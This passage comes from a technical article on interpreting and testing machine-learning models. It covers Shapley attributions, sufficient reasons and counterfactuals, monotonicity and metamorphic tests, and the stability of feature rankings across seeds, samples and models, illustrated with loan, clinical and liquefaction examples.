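|---|---|---|
| 15% | Normal income and normal debt | Low income, or high debt |
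| 25% | Normal debt | High debt |
| 35% | Normal income, or normal debt | Low income together with high debt |

The Shapley values of the risk score are 20 and 30 in every row. But at a limit of 25%, income makes no difference to this applicant's refusal, because the risk would still be 30% with a normal income. An applicant who read the attributions as advice might waste effort on raising their income.

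The last two columns are related, because every counterfactual changes at least one feature from each sufficient reason. Otherwise, that reason would still guarantee the old decision. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) use this relation to find one kind of explanation from the other. They illustrate the search with a small decision tree with four binary features. For an input of four zeros, they check all 16 groups of features and find one sufficient reason, made up of the second, third and fourth features. Changing any one of those three alone reverses the prediction.

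Both kinds of explanation are much harder to compute for larger models. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if it is the nearest one, because then no smaller change alters the decision. Practical programs usually search near the case until they find some input with a different outcome. This counterfactual is weak, because a closer one may exist.

Sufficient reasons are often too long to be useful. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite psychological research that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once. One solution is to accept a high probability instead of a guarantee. For a group of features K, the probability is

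P[f(z) = f(x) | zK = xK]

which is the chance that a random case z gets the same decision as x if it shares x's values on K. At a limit of 35%, suppose that 80% of applicants with high debt also have a low income. "High debt" then leads to refusal with a probability of 80%.

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, are rules of this type. An anchor's precision is the share of the cases it covers that get the same decision, and its coverage is the share of all cases it applies to. Both matter, since a rule can have 100% precision and apply to almost nobody. Finding the best short explanation of this kind is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, so no known method is fast in every case.

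### From single predictions to a global ranking

Analysts often summarise a model by computing attributions for many cases and averaging their sizes:

importance of feature j = (1/n) Σi |φj(case i)|

The absolute value stops positive and negative attributions from cancelling, but it also discards their direction, which most domain regularities are about. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) describes a model that predicts *E. coli* infection, trained on records of 52,554 intensive-care patients. SHAP ranked gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium among the most influential features. A doctor can't tell from this list whether the model associates infection with high or low potassium, and so can't check whether the association agrees with medical knowledge.

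The average also hides rare faults. Suppose a feature contributed one point of log-odds at the 21 Christchurch sites with very shallow groundwater and nothing at the other sites. Its average importance over all 7,291 sites would be about 0.003, and it would probably rank last. Plotting every attribution against the feature's value avoids much of this loss because the plot keeps the signs and shows the unusual cases.

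Koriche and Bounia build a global explanation without attributions. They average the probability in their formula over all cases and look for the group K with the highest average. Income alone might explain one of the bank model's refusals, but predicting its decisions across all applicants might require both income and debt. Their algorithm comes close to the best group in manageable time if K is small. This guarantee assumes that the features are independent, but income and debt rarely are.

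### High is not the same as rising

An attribution measures how far a feature moves the prediction from a reference. Readers can easily mistake this for the effect of a small change in the feature. In the pneumonia model, for example, patients aged 40 and 45 both get −0.27 for age, but being 45 instead of 40 makes no difference to the score.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this gap can't be closed for a large class of methods, which have two properties:

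- Completeness: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the reference population.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near a case fixed, whatever it is (for example, a prediction that falls as a feature rises), and changes the model further away, where some of the reference population lies. This shifts the average and with it the attribution, which can take any value. Two models can therefore have identical attributions for a feature even if, near the case, one model's prediction rises with that feature and the other's falls.

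The theorem limits how well any test can perform using only the attribution. If a test has at least an 80% chance of detecting every model of the falling kind, there is a model of the rising kind for which it gives a false alarm at least 80% of the time. Guessing "falling" at random 80% of the time does equally well. The result applies only to model families that can represent piecewise linear functions, such as neural networks.

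It is a worst-case result, so attributions might still work for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a simple family of curves, ax^n − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. Under their conditions, the sign of the attribution differed from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on standard data sets, ten per data set, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether an increase or a decrease would raise the output. On simple tabular data, plain gradients and LIME could do better.

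These experiments used only neural networks, so they don't show how often SHAP misleads people about boosted trees, which are common for tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model as many times as necessary, which requires no attribution. This directly tests whether the model follows a regularity such as "stronger shaking never lowers the risk".

Attributions divide the difference between a model's prediction and a reference value among the input features, and completeness ensures that they add up to that difference. Their defenders usually say that they were never meant to give slopes, which is a fair defence of the mathematics but not of how people use attributions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival, a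 conclusion the values can't support.

### Large values for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in no sufficient reason for it. One of their examples is a model with three binary features. If the first is 1, the model returns the second; otherwise it returns the third. For the input (1, 0, 1), the model returns 0, and the first two features are enough to guarantee that output. With all eight inputs equally likely, the Shapley values are −0.25, −0.375 and +0.125. The third feature gets a nonzero value although the model doesn't use it for this input.

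They also report cases in which an irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one. A made-up loan model shows how this can happen. It predicts a 10% risk for every applicant with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, the predicted risk is 0% for homeowners and 40% for tenants. If all four combinations are equally common, the average prediction is 15%.

For a homeowner with a guarantor, the prediction falls from 15% to 10% if the guarantor comes first in the calculation. If home ownership comes first, the prediction falls to 5%, and the guarantor then raises it to 10%. The guarantor's two effects, −5 and +5 points, cancel out, so its Shapley value is zero, while home ownership gets −5 points. Yet with a guarantor, the prediction is 10% whether or not the applicant owns a home.

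Shapley values and sufficient reasons describe different things. Home ownership lowers the risk when nothing else is known, and a Shapley value has to count that effect because it averages over the orders in which features become known. Even so, it is a mistake to read a Shapley value of zero as "this feature didn't matter", as people usually do.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), from the critics' own line of research, partly defends Shapley values. It attributes the faults to the choice of v(S), not to Shapley's formula, and proposes replacements for v(S). *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts one that resembles the voting games in which Shapley values were first used to measure political power. A group of features scores 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the loan example, the guarantor then gets 1 and home ownership gets 0. The new scores no longer divide the risk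 into percentage points, and the replacements for v(S) are at least as hard to compute as the original.

### When an explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues ask what someone can learn about a model from one explanation. Before seeing it, the person knows the prediction and perhaps the type of model, such as "a decision tree". Many models fit that description. An explanation is informative if the models that also fit the explanation form a less flexible set. The paper measures flexibility by how well the set can match random labels σi, each +1 or −1, on n random cases:

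Rn = E[ max over models f of (1/n) Σi σi f(xi) ]

This quantity is the Rademacher complexity. The results depend on how complicated the trees may be.

| Explanation | Trees of limited depth | Trees of any depth |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Informative | Not informative |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Informative | Not informative |
| Anchor with 100% precision | Informative | Informative |
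| Weak counterfactual | Informative | Not informative |
| Strong counterfactual | Informative | Informative |

SHAP fails for deep trees because its values depend only on the average prediction and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the case. When features are continuous, other cases almost never share one, so a deep enough tree can predict anything for them and still produce the same SHAP values. Anchors with full precision and strong counterfactuals avoid this problem because they guarantee the decision for a whole region of inputs.

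Günther and colleagues discuss the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, since an applicant doesn't want to reconstruct the bank's model. They reply that every practical method produces its explanation by testing the model on other inputs, so the explanation has to depend on how the model behaves on those inputs. They also argue that it is hard to judge a method formally if each explanation stands alone. This answer is convincing for someone checking a model's reasoning, who needs to know whether a pattern holds beyond one case, but less so for an applicant who only wants to know what set their application apart.

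The result also doesn't show how much information an explanation contains. Developers normally limit the depth and number of trees, so the worst case may not apply to their models, but an explanation labelled "informative" in the table could still contain very little information. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers publish more than the explanation itself, such as a guarantee that it stays nearly the same for all similar cases.

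Zhang and colleagues are more permissive about clinical models. They accept explanations made after training if researchers also test their stability, report them openly and validate the model clinically. If a readable model predicts about as well, they want researchers to use it as a benchmark. They add that even stable SHAP values are not evidence of causes.

### Testing necessity and sufficiency

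If an explanation ranks a feature first, changing that feature should often change the decision, and giving its value to other cases should often produce the same decision. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, turn these two expectations into scores:

- Necessity: change one feature of a case, leave the others alone, and record the share of changes that alter the decision.
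- Sufficiency: take cases that got the opposite decision, give them the original case's value for the feature, and record the share that switch to its decision.

At a limit of 25%, the loan applicant's high debt has a necessity and a sufficiency of 1, while their low income scores 0 on both. At a limit of 35%, changing either feature would reverse the refusal, so each has a necessity of 1. If the three approved combinations are equally common, each feature has a sufficiency of 1/3, because the model refuses only applicants who have both high debt and low income.

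Chowdhury and colleagues applied the scores to a database of more than 200 sites where companies had drilled for oil or gas. Specialists had graded signs of hydrocarbons in the seismic data for each site, and four models used these grades to predict whether drilling would succeed. The models correctly predicted the outcome at about 71% to 75% of the test sites. For each model, the researchers checked whether the features that LIME and SHAP ranked first were also the most necessary and the most sufficient.

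| Model | Necessity follows LIME's ranking | Necessity follows SHAP's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Less clearly than for the random forest | Yes |
| Random forest | Yes | Yes |
| Naive Bayes | No | No |
| Combination of all three | No | No |

In the last two rows, the second-ranked feature was more necessary than the first. SHAP was better at ranking features by sufficiency, and did so fairly well for all four models. Two analysts who each ran a different test could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same explanations.

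A faithful explanation can still fail these tests. The loan applicant's low income and high debt have Shapley values of 20 and 30, but they have equal necessity and equal sufficiency whether the limit is 15% or 35%. The Shapley values divide up a risk score, while the tests measure only whether the decision changes. The tests also alter one feature at a time, as if the features were independent, so they can create impossible inputs, and they miss features that matter only in combination. At a limit of 15%, for example, correcting income or debt alone doesn't change the decision, so both have a necessity of 0, even though correcting both would get the applicant the loan.

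An explanation can be faithful to a model and still describe patterns that won't hold at new sites. The random forest passed the necessity test with both methods, but it classified 100% of its training sites correctly and only about 75% of the test sites, a sign that it had memorised much of its training data.

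## How is a known regularity turned into a test of the model?

The expectation that people with higher incomes are less likely to default is too vague to test. It might apply to any two applicants, or only to applicants who are alike in everything except income. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, define both versions. For a score f that should rise with feature i, they are

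strong monotonicity: f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xi ≤ x′i

weak monotonicity: f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xi ≤ x′i and all other features are equal

Under the strong version, a bank would have to rate an applicant who earns €1 more than another at least as highly, however large the higher earner's debts. Specialists almost always mean the weak version.

### Stating the test in advance

The plan that specialists write before anyone sees an explanation of the model needs an exact entry for each test. One of the bank's could look like this:

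| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Regularity | A higher income never raises the predicted risk of default |
| Conditions | All else stays equal, and the new income is within the range of the training data |
| Source | A named study or lending guideline |
| Change | Income rises by 10% |
| Tolerance | Increases in risk of up to 0.5 percentage points don't count |
| Cases | 1,000 applicants kept out of training |

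Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, drew up a list of 12 such tests for models used in intensive care. In one, adding two points to a standard organ failure score must not lower the predicted risk of death. They cite a guideline or other published source for nearly every test. The tolerance is one percentage point for tests of direction and five for tests of features that should make no difference. Wu and colleagues plan to have two or three doctors review the list, and to revise or drop any test with less than 80% agreement.

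Thresholds can be equally precise. Kumar's rule that deep groundwater rules out lateral spreading becomes

f(g, ℓ, s, p) ≤ 0 for all inputs with g > 5

where f is the log-odds score, g is the groundwater depth in metres, and the other letters stand for distance to a free face, slope and shaking.

Some cases will neither pass nor fail, so *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) has separate verdicts for cases outside a rule's conditions, differences that may only be numerical error, and inconclusive results. Without these verdicts, a model could appear to pass a test that could not be run.

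### Direction

Suppose the bank raises the income of each of its 1,000 applicants by 10% in the model's input, and the predicted risk goes up for 37 of them. The violation rate is 3.7%, but the bank needs to look at the individual cases to interpret that rate.

| What happened | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Risk rose by no more than 0.5 points | 22 |
| The new income was higher than any in the training data | 3 |
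| Income crossed €50,000, and risk rose by 2 to 6 points | 12 |

The first 22 are within the tolerance, and the next three are outside the test's conditions. The last 12 are more serious. If only 16 of the 1,000 applicants crossed €50,000, the violation rate among them is 75%, which suggests a fault at that point in the income range.

The bank should then check whether the changed inputs are realistic. Suppose the model also uses the share of income that goes to debt payments. An applicant who earns €48,000 a year and pays €14,400 toward debt has a share of 30%. After a 10% raise, the share should fall to about 27%. If the test leaves it at 30%, it describes someone whose debt payments have also grown by 10%, and a higher predicted risk might be reasonable. The bank has to recalculate the share and run the test again before concluding that the model is wrong.

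The test can also miss a fault if the change is too large. If the predicted risk is too high only between €50,000 and €51,000, moving an applicant from €48,000 to €52,800 won't reveal it. Repeating the test with smaller steps would. Even if the test finds no violations among 1,000 applicants, the true violation rate could be up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### Irrelevance and size

To test whether a model ignores a feature, an analyst changes its value and measures how much the predictions change. For example, the bank could change the branch recorded for each applicant. It should average the absolute shifts in the predictions and count the decisions that change. This test detects only direct use of the feature. A model that doesn't use an applicant's ethnicity directly could still use their postcode as a proxy for it.

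Tests of effect size compare the model's effect per unit with a published one. If a study finds that the odds of death are 1.4 times as high for each extra decade of age, an additive model's score should rise by about log(1.4) = 0.34 per decade. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age score rises by 0.62 between ages 50 and 86, or about 0.17 per decade, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.19.

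Compared with the hypothetical study, the model's effect of age would be half the expected size, but this wouldn't necessarily be an error. The pneumonia model has 45 other features, and some of them probably account for part of the effect of age. A study that adjusted only for sex would attribute more of the risk to age. The comparison is fair only if the study and the model hold roughly the same features constant, so a test of the effect's size needs a much wider tolerance than a test of its direction.

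Some reported effect sizes can't be used to test whether a model relies on a known risk factor. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) divides people into groups with low and high predicted risk of diabetes, and finds that the groups' average glucose levels differ by 1.47 standard deviations and their average body mass index (BMI) by 1.45. But a model that used only glucose could produce a large difference in BMI, because people with high glucose tend to be heavier.

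### Metamorphic testing

Tests of direction and irrelevance compare predictions for related inputs, so they don't require the correct answer for either. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Chen, who proposed it for programs whose correct output is unknown or impractical to find. *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies it to predictions about rivers under conditions that have not yet occurred.

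A test can specify how much the output should change, as well as the direction. If a model predicts the potential energy −GMm/r, doubling the distance r must halve the output. A test can also change several features together. For example, Wu and colleagues propose a test that raises a patient's heart rate while lowering their blood pressure, and requires that the predicted risk of sepsis doesn't fall.

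Wu and colleagues tried five simpler tests on models of heart disease, using 61 test patients. The models had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.90, but they broke most of the rules often.

| Change | Expected effect on risk | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age + 5 years | No fall | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Blood pressure + 15 mmHg | No fall | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Cholesterol + 30 mg/dl | No fall | 80% | 46% | 30% |
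| ST depression + 1 | No fall | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| Sex swapped | No change | 87% | 64% | 28% |

In a logistic regression, a single coefficient sets the direction of cholesterol's effect, so higher cholesterol lowers the predicted risk for all 61 patients. The violation rate is 80% instead of 100% because very small changes fall within the tolerance and aren't counted.

ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace, is a standard sign of heart disease, yet all three models predict lower risk for most patients when it increases. This may be because the models were trained on a copy of the data with reversed labels. In the original records, 139 of the 303 patients (46%) had heart disease, but Wu and colleagues report 54.5%, which is close to the share who did not. If so, the models were predicting the absence of heart disease, and the direction for ST depression was correct. The tests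 would then have exposed an error that the AUC could not, because reversing the labels in both the training and test data leaves the AUC unchanged.

The rule about sex is also doubtful because sex is an established risk factor for heart disease, so a medically sound model could fail this test. Wu and colleagues took the rule from fairness testing and had not yet carried out the review by doctors, which might have caught the problem.

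### Proof instead of sampling

Testing a sample of cases can miss violations, and some search methods miss far more than others. Sharma and Wehrheim trained 90 models and used three methods to search each one for violations of weak monotonicity. Two of the three were ordinary random testing, which found violations in 42 models, and a version that spreads its test cases more evenly, which found them in 58.

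The paper's own method found violations in 68 models. It trains a decision tree as a surrogate for the model, calculates where the tree violates monotonicity, and then tries those inputs on the model itself. It was the only method to find violations in two models from a program that was supposed to guarantee monotonicity. But it missed some violations that other methods found, and when it finds none, that proves only that the surrogate is monotone.

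Analysts with access to a model's trees can prove whether the property holds for the model itself. Kumar illustrates this with two small trees and the rule about deep groundwater. At depths over 5 m, the first tree contributes 0.05 if the shaking is at least 0.42 g, and −0.1 otherwise. The second contributes 0.2 within 1 km of a free face, and −0.3 further away. Only four totals are possible, and the largest is 0.25, which means "yes". The rule therefore fails, for example, at a depth of 5.5 m, a distance of 0.5 km and shaking of 0.45 g.

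Kumar's real XGBoost model has 100 trees with 2,380 end points, so he used a solver. This is a program that either finds an input meeting a list of conditions or proves that none exists. The solver found a case at a depth of 5.001 m where the model predicted "yes" with a probability of 52%. It also found a site where raising the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the model's log-odds score by 0.15.

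Checking each tree separately is a shorter way to prove that the model's output never falls as shaking increases. If no tree's output falls, their sum can't fall either. On a model that Kumar had trained to follow this rule, checking all the trees separately took 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 seconds for checking the whole model at once. A tree whose output falls doesn't prove that the model violates the rule, because the other trees may outweigh it.

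A proof covers only the range of inputs that the analyst specifies. Kumar's proof covers shaking between 0.33 g and 0.57 g, so it guarantees nothing about a stronger earthquake. Because it also covers input combinations within that range that may never occur, analysts still have to check whether a counterexample is realistic.

Proofs are harder for neural networks. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for an important class of networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical programs calculate guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each neuron's value. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that these programs can now handle much larger networks than they could until recently.

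### Scores of agreement with experts

Another approach is to compare a model's attributions with what specialists expect. The simplest score is the share of features whose attribution has the expected sign. With four features, randomly chosen signs would match at least three of the expected ones 31% of the time, so a score of 75% is weak evidence.

A model can get a perfect score and still violate the rule. Kumar's XGBoost model gives one site a 91% probability of spreading although its groundwater is 5.65 m deep. SHAP assigns +1.67 to distance, +0.61 to shaking, +0.52 to slope and −0.12 to groundwater. Kumar notes that an engineer would find this reasonable, since the site appears to be close to a free face, with strong shaking and a steep slope. The negative sign for deep groundwater is also correct, but under the rule deep groundwater should outweigh every other feature, and here it has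 the smallest attribution.

Other scores compare rankings. *Odds-Structured Distributional Regression for Interpretable Time-to-Event Prediction* (Versnjak, Welte and colleagues, 2026) lists the features described as important in clinical guidelines and earlier studies. Its agreement score is the probability that a random feature from the list has a larger average attribution than a random feature outside it, so 0.5 is chance level. The study used records of 9,105 severely ill patients and of 160 patients with a narrowed aorta. Accuracy in the table is roughly the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order. LRP, like Integrated Gradients, is an attribution method for neural networks.

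| Patients | Model | Attribution method | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | Their own model | LRP | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Severely ill | DeepHit | Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Severely ill | DeepHit | SHAP | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Narrowed aorta | Their own model | LRP | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Narrowed aorta | DeepSurv | LRP | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Narrowed aorta | Cox regression | Coefficients | 0.68 | 0.66 |

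DeepHit's agreement depends on how the analyst explains it, although its predictions are the same in both rows. On the smaller data set, Cox regression had the highest accuracy and much lower agreement than the other two models in the table. (The accuracy figures there are very uncertain because there are so few patients.)

The score also ignores the sign of each effect, so a model whose predicted risk fell with age could score just as well. It can penalise sensible models too. Versnjak and colleagues found that a do-not-resuscitate order was one of the main drivers of predicted deaths among the severely ill, which is plausible, but it isn't on their list, so a model loses points for relying on it.

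Test results can also depend on how analysts process attributions. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three versions of the attributions with the parts of a heart trace that experts marked. One version keeps only positive attributions, and another ignores signs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers report such choices and how they grouped the features. Results also vary with the choice of experts. *T-FIX* (2025), which scores written explanations in seven fields, lets users replace the criteria when experts disagree.

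### Controls

Control experiments can show how much of a result comes from the method. One such experiment adds several columns of random numbers to the data and retrains the model. If a random column ranks as more important than an applicant's years in their job, the importance of those years may also be due to chance.

Another check is to shuffle the labels, retrain, and recalculate the agreement score. Shuffling destroys any real connection between features and outcomes, so the score should fall to about 0.5. If it only falls to 0.7, a score of 0.78 for the real model is much less impressive. This could happen when some features are often missing. Versnjak and colleagues enter missing values as zeros, which usually get no attribution. Features that are nearly always recorded, as age tends to be, might therefore rank high whatever the model has learned.

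Analysts should also check that their tests can detect a fault. The bank could change some training labels so that more people earning between €50,000 and €55,000 are recorded as defaulting, retrain the model, confirm that it has learned the false pattern, and run the income test. If the test misses the pattern, a pass on the original model is weak evidence that the model has no such fault. Repeating this with weaker patterns shows how small a fault the test can detect.

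A planted fault has to reach the part of the test it is meant to check. Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of blood pressure in both the training and test data and retrained their models. The AUC changed by at most 0.007. The violation rate for blood pressure fell to zero from between 31% and 67%, but only because their filter for impossible values had excluded every patient. A reading of 130 had become −130, and adding 15 gave −115, which is still impossible. A simple range check would have found the error without a model. Logistic regression can also flip the sign of the reversed feature's coefficient, which leaves its predictions unchanged.

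### Explanations after the fact

A common objection to comparing a model with domain knowledge is that specialists can find a reason for almost any pattern once they have seen it. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) is open to this objection. The paper studies a model with 301 rules that predicts arm lymphedema, a swelling that can follow radiotherapy for breast cancer. Each factor is scored by how it appears across the rules. BMI scored highest, and the number of lymph nodes with cancer and the radiotherapy technique also scored above average. The paper describes all three as consistent with the medical literature.

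But they describe no predictions made before the ranking, and the score doesn't account for direction, so a rule linking low BMI to high risk would count as much as the opposite rule. Their formula, as printed, is also odd. If a factor appears in a share p of the rules, and the rules have equal length and weight, its relevance falls as p × log(1/p) rises. That product is about 0.05 when p is 1% and 0.09 when p is 90%, so a factor in 1% of the rules would outrank one in 90% of them.

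Suppose a model ranks 20 factors, and doctors could find published support for 15 of them. If the ranking were random, the top three would all look consistent with the literature 40% of the time. If the doctors had named their top three in advance, a random ranking would match them once in 1,140 times.

Stating a regularity in advance is therefore a good answer to the objection, provided the statement is specific. Almost any model would fit "BMI matters", but a model could violate "risk never falls as BMI rises above 25". Even then, specialists who have already worked with the same data may be repeating what they saw in it.

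When nobody thought of a pattern in advance, an analyst can instead mix the model's real curves with reversed copies and ask specialists to judge them without knowing which are which. If the specialists accept 90% of the real curves and 60% of the reversed ones, their approval multiplies the odds that a curve is real by 1.5. If they accept 10% of the reversed ones, it multiplies the odds by nine. Specialists who easily spot a reversed curve might still accept one with a subtler fault, such as a false dip at €50,000, so the planted curves should include subtler faults too.

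## How does one test whether a pattern is repeatable?

A model might pass the bank's income test because it has learned how borrowers behave, or because of the random seed used in its training. To find out which, the bank can repeat the analysis, changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the explanation method | Model and cases | Rerun LIME or SHAP with new seeds |
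| Training seed | Data and settings | Retrain with, say, 20 seeds |
| Sample | Type of model and settings | Retrain on resampled data |
| Model | Data | Explain several models of similar accuracy |
| Site or period | Features and method | Repeat the analysis at another bank or in another year |

If several of these change at once, the bank can measure the total variation but can't tell where it came from.

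### Measures of agreement

Suppose the bank trains two models and ranks the features of each by importance.

| Rank | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income | Income |
| 2 | Debt | Late payments |
| 3 | Late payments | Debt |
| 4 | Age | Age |
| 5 | Years in job | Savings |

The lists share four features and contain six distinct features in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the number of shared features by the length of one list, which gives 4/5, or 0.80. The term "top-five overlap" could refer to either measure.

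Neither number depends on the order of the features within the lists or on whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, though other measures do.

| Measure | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position, divided by 5 | 0.40 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign, divided by 5 | 0.60, if only age has opposite signs |
| Average overlap | Shared fraction of the top 1, top 2 and so on up to the top 5, averaged | 0.86 |
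| Spearman rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] | 0.89 |

In the last row, d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. Spearman's measure is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It requires complete rankings, so the example assumes that the bank has only these six features, which puts savings sixth for model A and years in job sixth for model B.

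The overlap between two top-five lists is hard to interpret without knowing how many features there were to choose from. With six features, any two lists share at least four, so the lowest possible overlap is 0.67. With 47 features, two random lists would overlap by about 0.06 on average.

For a curve, the usual tool is the bootstrap. The bank draws as many applicants as it has in its data, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It then retrains the model and plots the income curve, repeating the whole process perhaps 200 times. The middle 95% of the scores at each income form an interval. To check a rule such as "risk never rises with income", it is better to run the income test on each of the 200 models and count the violations. The intervals don't test the rule directly, because the curves could all fall steadily at different heights, which would make the intervals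 wide although every curve obeys the rule. If the predicted risk jumps at €50,000 in 190 of the models, the jump is probably not an accident of which applicants are in the sample.

### Random seeds

LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP both rely on random sampling, so rerunning either one on the same model and applicant can give a different explanation. The remedy is to increase the number of samples until the explanations stabilize, as Krishna and colleagues did in some of their experiments.

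A repeatable result can still be wrong, so it helps to test the explanation program on a model for which the correct answer is known. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) compared its program's SHAP values for a logistic regression with those from the exact formula, and they differed by less than 0.000005.

Retraining adds a different kind of randomness. A random forest, for example, builds each tree from a random part of the data. In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) trained five forests with different seeds on each of 12 data sets. For every case, they counted how many different features appeared across the five forests' lists of most important features. With 50 features and lists of the top 10%, the count can range from 5, if the lists are identical, to 25, if they have no features in common.

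Local MDI+, the paper's own method, produced the fewest different features on most data sets, usually followed by TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for trees, and then LIME. But Local MDI+ rewrites each tree as a linear formula and refits it to the labels with a penalty on large coefficients. It therefore describes a smoothed version of the forest, and some of its stability may come from the smoothing. Stability alone doesn't show that a method describes the model accurately, since a method that gave the same list for every model would be perfectly stable.

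### New samples

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) ran the largest resampling test described here so far. They randomly split benchmark tables into training and test data 100 times and recalculated feature importance each time with a range of common methods. The feature rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. On one DNA data set, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method had one below 0.3. No method was the most stable on all data sets, and simple models did not always have more stable rankings than complicated ones.

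Within nearly every data set, the more accurate methods were also no more stable than the others. One reason is that correlated features can replace each other without affecting the predictions. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) gives an example from linear models that use only a few features. One analysis found feature 599 where another had feature 600, with a similar importance score. An overlap measure counts this as a change, although the two features may carry almost the same information. Analysts can avoid this by grouping strongly correlated features before they compare lists.

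Resampling also assumes that the cases are independent, but neighbouring sites in Christchurch have similar soil and experienced similar shaking. If the 21 sites with very shallow groundwater came from two neighbourhoods, they would be closer to two observations than to 21. Resampling sites one by one would ignore this, and the 21 would have a below-average rate of spreading in more than 999 of every 1,000 resamples. Resampling whole neighbourhoods would show how little evidence there is. For the same reason, a hospital should resample patients rather than visits.

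### Two measures, two rankings

Balfaqih and Arief studied 5,964 shipments of medicines and test kits from a US aid programme. They trained six models to predict whether a shipment went by air or by surface, using 47 features, 38 of them indicators for the destination country. They repeated the training and the SHAP analysis 20 times and compared all 190 pairs of runs.

Across all 47 features, logistic regression had the most repeatable ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.917. The two tree ensembles, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, averaged 0.76 to 0.79. But the tree ensembles had the most repeatable top-five lists, with overlaps of 0.76 for the random forest and 0.80 for gradient boosting. The overlap for a baseline neural network was 0.38, or slightly fewer than three shared features out of five.

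The measures disagree because Spearman's formula counts a move from 40th to 45th place as much as a move from 1st to 6th. Most of the 47 features hardly affect the tree ensembles, so tiny differences in importance decide their order.

| What changes between runs | Average rank correlation | Average top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Places 11 to 47 are in random order | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Places 1 to 10 are in random order | 0.99 | 0.35 |

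Someone who wants to know which features matter most should look at the top of the list. The rank correlation is more useful for someone who suspects that a minor feature has an effect it shouldn't have, but a direct test of that feature would be better.

The study doesn't separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the sample, because each run changed both the seed and the data split. Each training set contained 80% of the shipments, so any two shared about 80% of their shipments. A completely new set of shipments would probably change the rankings more.

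The most important features also differed between models. Average test accuracies were similar, between 83.3% and 86.8%, but the average overlap between two models' top-five feature lists was only 0.44 (range 0.11 to 1.00 across the 15 pairs). Logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on the destination, especially Nigeria and Zambia. The largest network and the tree ensembles relied more on the quantity, weight, price and value of the goods. The rank correlations between models were high (0.83 to 0.98) and obscured most of these differences, because the models had largely the same unimportant features.

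Balfaqih and Arief checked whether the explanations were faulty. Replacing each model's five most important features, according to SHAP, with average values changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. The models therefore seem to use different information. Balfaqih and Arief advise logistics teams to act only on features that rank highly in every model, such as quantity and the indicator for Nigeria, and to treat the others as hypotheses.

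### The set of good models

Statisticians call this situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed studying all the good models together. They call this group the Rashomon set:

R(ε) = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(reference model) + ε }

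F is a class of models, such as all linear models, and ε is the amount of extra error the analyst will tolerate. For each model in the set, they measure permutation importance as a ratio instead of a difference:

MR(f) = loss with the feature scrambled / original loss

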